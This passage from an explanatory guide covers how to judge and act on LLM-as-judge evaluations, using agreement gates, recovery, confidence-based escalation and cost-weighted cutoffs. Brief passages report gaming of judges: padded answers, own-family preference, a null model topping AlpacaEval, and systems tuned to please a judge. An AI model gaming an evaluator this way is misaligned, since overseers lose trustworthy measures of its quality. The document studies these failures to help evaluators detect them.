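Recovery was only 21%. The judge picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for a random choice.

The two results fit together because some prompts get better answers than others, whichever model responds. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompts and the correlation within them:

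r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r_between + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r_within

The correlation within prompts was 0.27, so the second term contributes about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. A judge that scored answers to the same prompt at random could still have an overall correlation of about 0.41, but its recovery would be zero.

Ties made the choice harder, since the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of same-prompt pairs. Easy comparisons can hide this weakness. Adding a deliberately bad answer for each prompt to the test raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at distinguishing the good answers from each other.

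Overall correlation may still help a team choose a judge for this task. When Landesberg tested five judges on 500 prompts, correlation ranked them in the same order as recovery did, from GPT-5.2 (correlation 0.87, recovery 69%) to Llama 3.3 70B (0.31 and 19%). But correlation can't predict how much a judge will improve the selection. In a pilot with 24 prompts and four answers from a single model, a correlation of 0.70 came with a recovery of only 2%. Landesberg took the main reference scores as given, so recovery measures agreement with those scores, which may differ from what users want.

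Asking the judge to compare answers directly can help. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But when GPT-4.1-mini compared every pair among four answers, recovery was 12%, worse than the 26% from scoring them one at a time. In a pilot with 40 prompts, GPT-5 also did worse with comparisons (69%) than with individual scores (80%). A team should test the exact selection method it plans to use on answers of similar quality.

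Training on preferences also depends on differences between answers to the same prompt, so a judge that distinguishes poorly between such answers would probably provide a poor training signal. Landesberg did not train any models, so this remains a prediction.

### A gate that controls claims

An evaluator can also decide in advance which results will justify which claims. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) does this for AI systems that explain investment decisions, where the returns that would show which system was right arrive much later. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B each made 250 decisions about a cryptocurrency portfolio and explained them. Claude, GPT and Gemini then graded all the explanations from 1 to 5 on six dimensions.

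Before scoring began, the researchers fixed a gate based on weighted kappa, averaged over the three pairs of judges:

| Average kappa | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | A ranking or a claim about the dimension |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | A finding about the judges or the rubric only |
| Below 0.2 | No ranking |

A claim also had to hold when any one judge was removed, and 100 control explanations tested whether the judges rewarded style over substance. Only claims that passed every test could be headlines, and the rest had to be qualified or dropped.

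The pooled scores easily passed the agreement gate, with a kappa of 0.72, and five of the six dimensions also passed, with kappas from 0.60 to 0.94. The sixth, awareness of constraints such as cash and borrowing limits, failed with a kappa of 0.20. Three differences between systems on that dimension were statistically significant. If the researchers had checked only the pooled kappa, they could have published those differences as firm findings, but because the dimension failed, they treated them as tentative.

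The judge-family check showed that Claude's first place was solid but the order of the other three systems was arbitrary. Claude ranked first with each judge alone and stayed first when the Claude judge was removed. But the ranking without that judge had a correlation of only 0.2 with the original. With four systems and the same winner, this means the other three came out in exactly the reverse order. Their averages were less than 0.03 points apart, so small changes could reverse them. The plan then required a fourth judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which found no significant difference between Qwen and Gemini. Chang and colleagues reported the three systems as tied.

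The controls are harder to interpret. Fifty long, confident but wrong explanations averaged 1.44 points, far below the 4.35 for ordinary ones, so the judges did not simply reward confident prose. But 50 short, correct explanations averaged only 1.54. Chang and colleagues concluded that the judges heavily penalize explanations of fewer than about 60 tokens, and qualified their claim that Claude ranked first.

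Length alone cannot explain the low scores. About 84% of Gemini's ordinary explanations were also under 60 tokens, compared with 3% of GPT-5.5's, yet the two systems' averages differed by only 0.009 points. A 2.8-point penalty on every short explanation would have put Gemini about 2.3 points behind. The low scores may instead come from how the researchers built the controls. The short control explanations had to avoid hedging, but one of the six dimensions grades how an explanation handles uncertainty, so some of the low scores may be correct under the rubric. It was still reasonable for the researchers to qualify the claim, because they could not tell what caused the low scores.

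The researchers also rewrote the failed dimension to require explicit arithmetic, such as checking the remaining cash against a limit. When GPT-5.5 regraded 120 explanations, Claude lost first place on that dimension to Qwen. The researchers did not test whether the three judges agreed more with the new wording. Even if the judges did, they may not have agreed more with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric increased agreement among judges but not between judges and people.

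The gate uses no human labels, because investment experts don't know the eventual returns either. It can stop a claim that depends on one judge or one vague criterion, but it can't detect a mistake that all the judges share.

### An invented leaderboard from score to decision

In this invented example, systems A, B and C answer the same 1,000 questions about tax rules. A judge made by A's developer gives each answer an overall pass or fail, and also passes or fails it on factual accuracy, completeness and clarity. The leaderboard shows A at 81.2%, B at 79.6% and C at 64.0%. A also has the highest score on each dimension, and C has the lowest. The evaluator then collects these diagnostics:

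| Diagnostic | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampling error | A leads B by 1.6 ± 2.6 points and C by 17.2 ± 3.5; B leads C by 15.6 ± 3.5 |
| Repeat run | 2% of verdicts change, about equally for each system |
| Agreement with people, 150 answers per system | Kappa is 0.71 overall, 0.74 for completeness, 0.70 for clarity and 0.18 for factual accuracy |
| Leads corrected with human labels | A trails B by 1 point (interval −9 to +7) and leads C by 14 (+6 to +22); B leads C by 15 (+7 to +23) |
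| Judge from a fourth developer | B 77.9%, A 76.8%, C 60.5% |
| Padding control | The first judge passes 8% of plain wrong answers and 26% of padded ones; the outside judge passes 9% and 11% |

A's lead over B is too small, given the sampling error, to rank one above the other. The repeat run shows that the judge is consistent, but that isn't further evidence that A is better.

Overall agreement with people looks respectable, but the judge barely measures factual accuracy, so the leaderboard can't support any claim about which system is more accurate. The corrected leads are enough to conclude that A and B are both better than C, but not to rank A against B.

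The outside judge reverses the order of the top two. Every score is lower, but A loses 4.4 points, while B and C lose an average of 2.6. A's extra loss of 1.8 points is a sign of family preference and is larger than its original lead.

Padding could also have helped A, because its answers are 40% longer than the others'. But padding can't explain A's lead over C, since the outside judge hardly rewards it and still puts A 16.3 points ahead. Both judges also rate A and B well above C on completeness and clarity.

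| Claim | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are better than C | Survives | **Act:** drop C from the shortlist |
| A and B beat C on every dimension | Narrows to completeness and clarity | **Act on the narrower claim:** publish only those two comparisons |
| A is the best system | Falls | **Gather more evidence,** if the order of A and B matters |
| A is more accurate than B | Falls | **Send to people:** have tax experts check accuracy before a release |

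More evidence is useful when the evaluator knows how to get it and the answer is worth the effort. Here, if people preferred different systems as often as the judge did, they would have to grade both answers to about 2,600 questions to measure a 1.6-point lead to within 1.6 points. A buyer who would accept either system would do better to choose the cheaper one. For factual accuracy, more verdicts from the same judge would not help, so people have to decide.

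### Accepting confident verdicts and escalating the rest

A team that needs a decision on every item can accept the judge's confident verdicts and send the rest to a stronger judge or a person.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose the confidence threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate. The team first has the judge assess a set of items that people have labeled. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it calculates an upper bound on the judge's error rate and stops before the bound exceeds the limit. In this invented example, the limit is 10% and the team accepts a 10% chance of choosing a bad threshold:

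| Threshold | Accepted verdicts | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 11.5% |

The team chooses 0.90. The observed error at 0.85 is also below 10%, but it could easily be low by luck.

GPT-4 agreed with people on 78% of Chatbot Arena comparisons when it judged all of them. With a target of 85% agreement, the method accepted verdicts on 63% of comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Setting GPT-4's threshold from the observed error alone met the target in only 54% of splits. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the method's accepted verdicts, and cheaper judges made the rest.

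Among other conditions, the guarantee requires the labeled items to come from the same source as the new ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by using different chatbots for calibration and testing, and the method still met its targets more than 90% of the time. A new topic or a system trained to please the judge could be a bigger violation. The guarantee also covers only agreement with human labels, which can be wrong.

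The guarantee also applies only to accepted verdicts as a group. If system B wrote 150 of 1,000 accepted answers, two thirds of the verdicts on B could be wrong even with an overall error rate of 10%. The guarantee does not cover items that the judge declines to assess. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for a judge that searches the web before it abstains. The judge flags the remaining items for human review, but the researchers left those items out instead of reviewing them.

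### What escalation to another model achieves

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested escalation with newer models in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. JEV returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. It cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers accepted JEV's verdict when its probability was at least 0.9 and sent the remaining cases to GPT-6.

They fixed this threshold before testing it on 1,610 new pairs of answers. The combination escalated 31.5% of pairs and cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone. It was right on 93.4% of pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6. Most of the pairs came from RewardBench, where JEV was already about as accurate as GPT-6. On JudgeBench's harder questions, the combination escalated 65% of pairs and cost 67% as much as GPT-6. It was 0.7 points less accurate there, but the difference was not statistically significant.

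Choosing the threshold requires labels from the material the judge will assess. In simulations, when the threshold was chosen from the observed loss of accuracy, accuracy fell by more than the permitted two points in 40% to 50% of draws. Requiring even a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points reduced that share to about 5% with roughly 100 labels.

Li and colleagues then tried the cautious rule live on 570 pairs from two new sets of questions. JEV alone was right on 76.1% of the pairs. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it escalated 74% of pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost.

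Escalation works only if the first judge is unsure when it is wrong. This was less often the case when the worse answer was the more elaborate one. On general responses with no reference text, JEV's confidence identified its errors no better than chance. JEV and two GPT judges were right 54% to 56% of the time on these responses, with an average confidence above 0.9. Sending those items to another LLM judge would not help, so people need to assess them.

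A second model also can't correct mistakes it shares with the first. GPT-6 made 15 of the 75 errors that JEV made on JudgeBench. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, combinations that started with JEV and escalated to inexpensive LLM judges beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen after seeing the answers, so escalating to another model mainly saves money.

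Other signs of confidence can be nearly useless. Landesberg tried checking the prompts on which the judge's two highest scores were closest. This was hardly better than checking prompts at random, because the top two scores were tied on 99% of prompts. Asking the judge for a range around each score worked better, but captured only 26% of the possible gain.

### Fixed cutoffs and the cost of error

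Krippendorff usually advises drawing firm conclusions only when alpha is at least 0.8, and tentative ones only when it is at least 0.667. Chang and colleagues fixed their cutoff in advance because a team that does so can't lower it after seeing a disappointing result.

But a cutoff that suits one task may be impossible to meet on another. *Rating Roulette* found an alpha of 0.48 between human graders on MT-Bench, so those graders would also fail a cutoff of 0.8. Uneven label frequencies, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues note are common in safety tests, can also push a good judge below the cutoff. The choice of cutoff can decide the outcome. In *ValueBlindBench*, the pooled kappa of 0.72 passed the cutoff of 0.4 and would have passed 0.667 but failed 0.8.

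A fixed cutoff also ignores which errors the judge makes. Suppose two judges assess the same 1,000 answers, of which 800 are good:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers failed | 100 | 10 |
| Bad answers passed | 10 | 73 |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cost if a wrong fail costs $5 and a wrong pass $100 | $1,500 | $7,350 |
| Cost if a wrong fail costs $5 and a wrong pass $1 | $510 | $123 |

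Alpha is about 0.70 for both the strict judge and the lenient one, so Krippendorff's rule doesn't distinguish between them. But the strict judge is much better for deciding whether to release medical advice, where a wrong pass can do serious harm, while the lenient one is better for collecting ideas that someone will read anyway.

The same reasoning gives a confidence threshold for single items. If a wrong verdict costs L, a reliable human review costs c, and the judge is right with probability q, review is worthwhile when

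(1 − q) × L > c

If a review costs $2 and a mistake costs $10, a team should escalate verdicts with a confidence below 0.80. If a mistake costs $200, the threshold rises to 0.99. These thresholds work only if the stated confidence is accurate. JEV was right on 97.8% of the items to which it assigned a probability of 1. Some of the apparent errors came from wrong benchmark labels, but a team that needs 99% accuracy could not rely on JEV's stated confidence alone.

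The harm from each kind of error is often hard to estimate, and people may disagree about it. But to make even a rough estimate, a team has to say which error it considers worse, and it can then set a cutoff in advance that reflects that choice.

### When a bare score is enough

Diagnostics are worth running only if they could change the decision. Suppose a developer tests two prompts for an internal tool on 100 questions, and the judge passes 85 answers from one prompt and 60 from the other. If the developer can switch back the next day, trying the higher-scoring prompt is sensible even without human labels.

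A judge's errors are also less likely to reverse a large gap. If system A is no better than B and the judge does better than chance, then, ignoring sampling error, A can appear 20 points ahead only if the judge's sensitivity or specificity differs by at least 20 points between the two systems.

In one comparison from Gibert and colleagues' study, a score alone would have been enough. Seven judges compared slide decks from the full system with decks that the same language model wrote directly from a short prompt. All seven preferred the full system's decks, by 8.5 to 16.9 points, so a team would have made the same choice whichever judge it used. The team could easily check that choice by showing a few decks to a banker.

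A large score gap is not always safe to act on. In Fiedler's biology test, the judge scored the better model far lower, and the null model topped AlpacaEval with an irrelevant answer. A bare score is therefore a poor basis for a decision when the systems write very differently or when someone has tuned one of them to the judge. It is also a poor basis for selecting training data, because a developer can undo a prompt change in minutes but may have to retrain a model to remove unwanted behavior.
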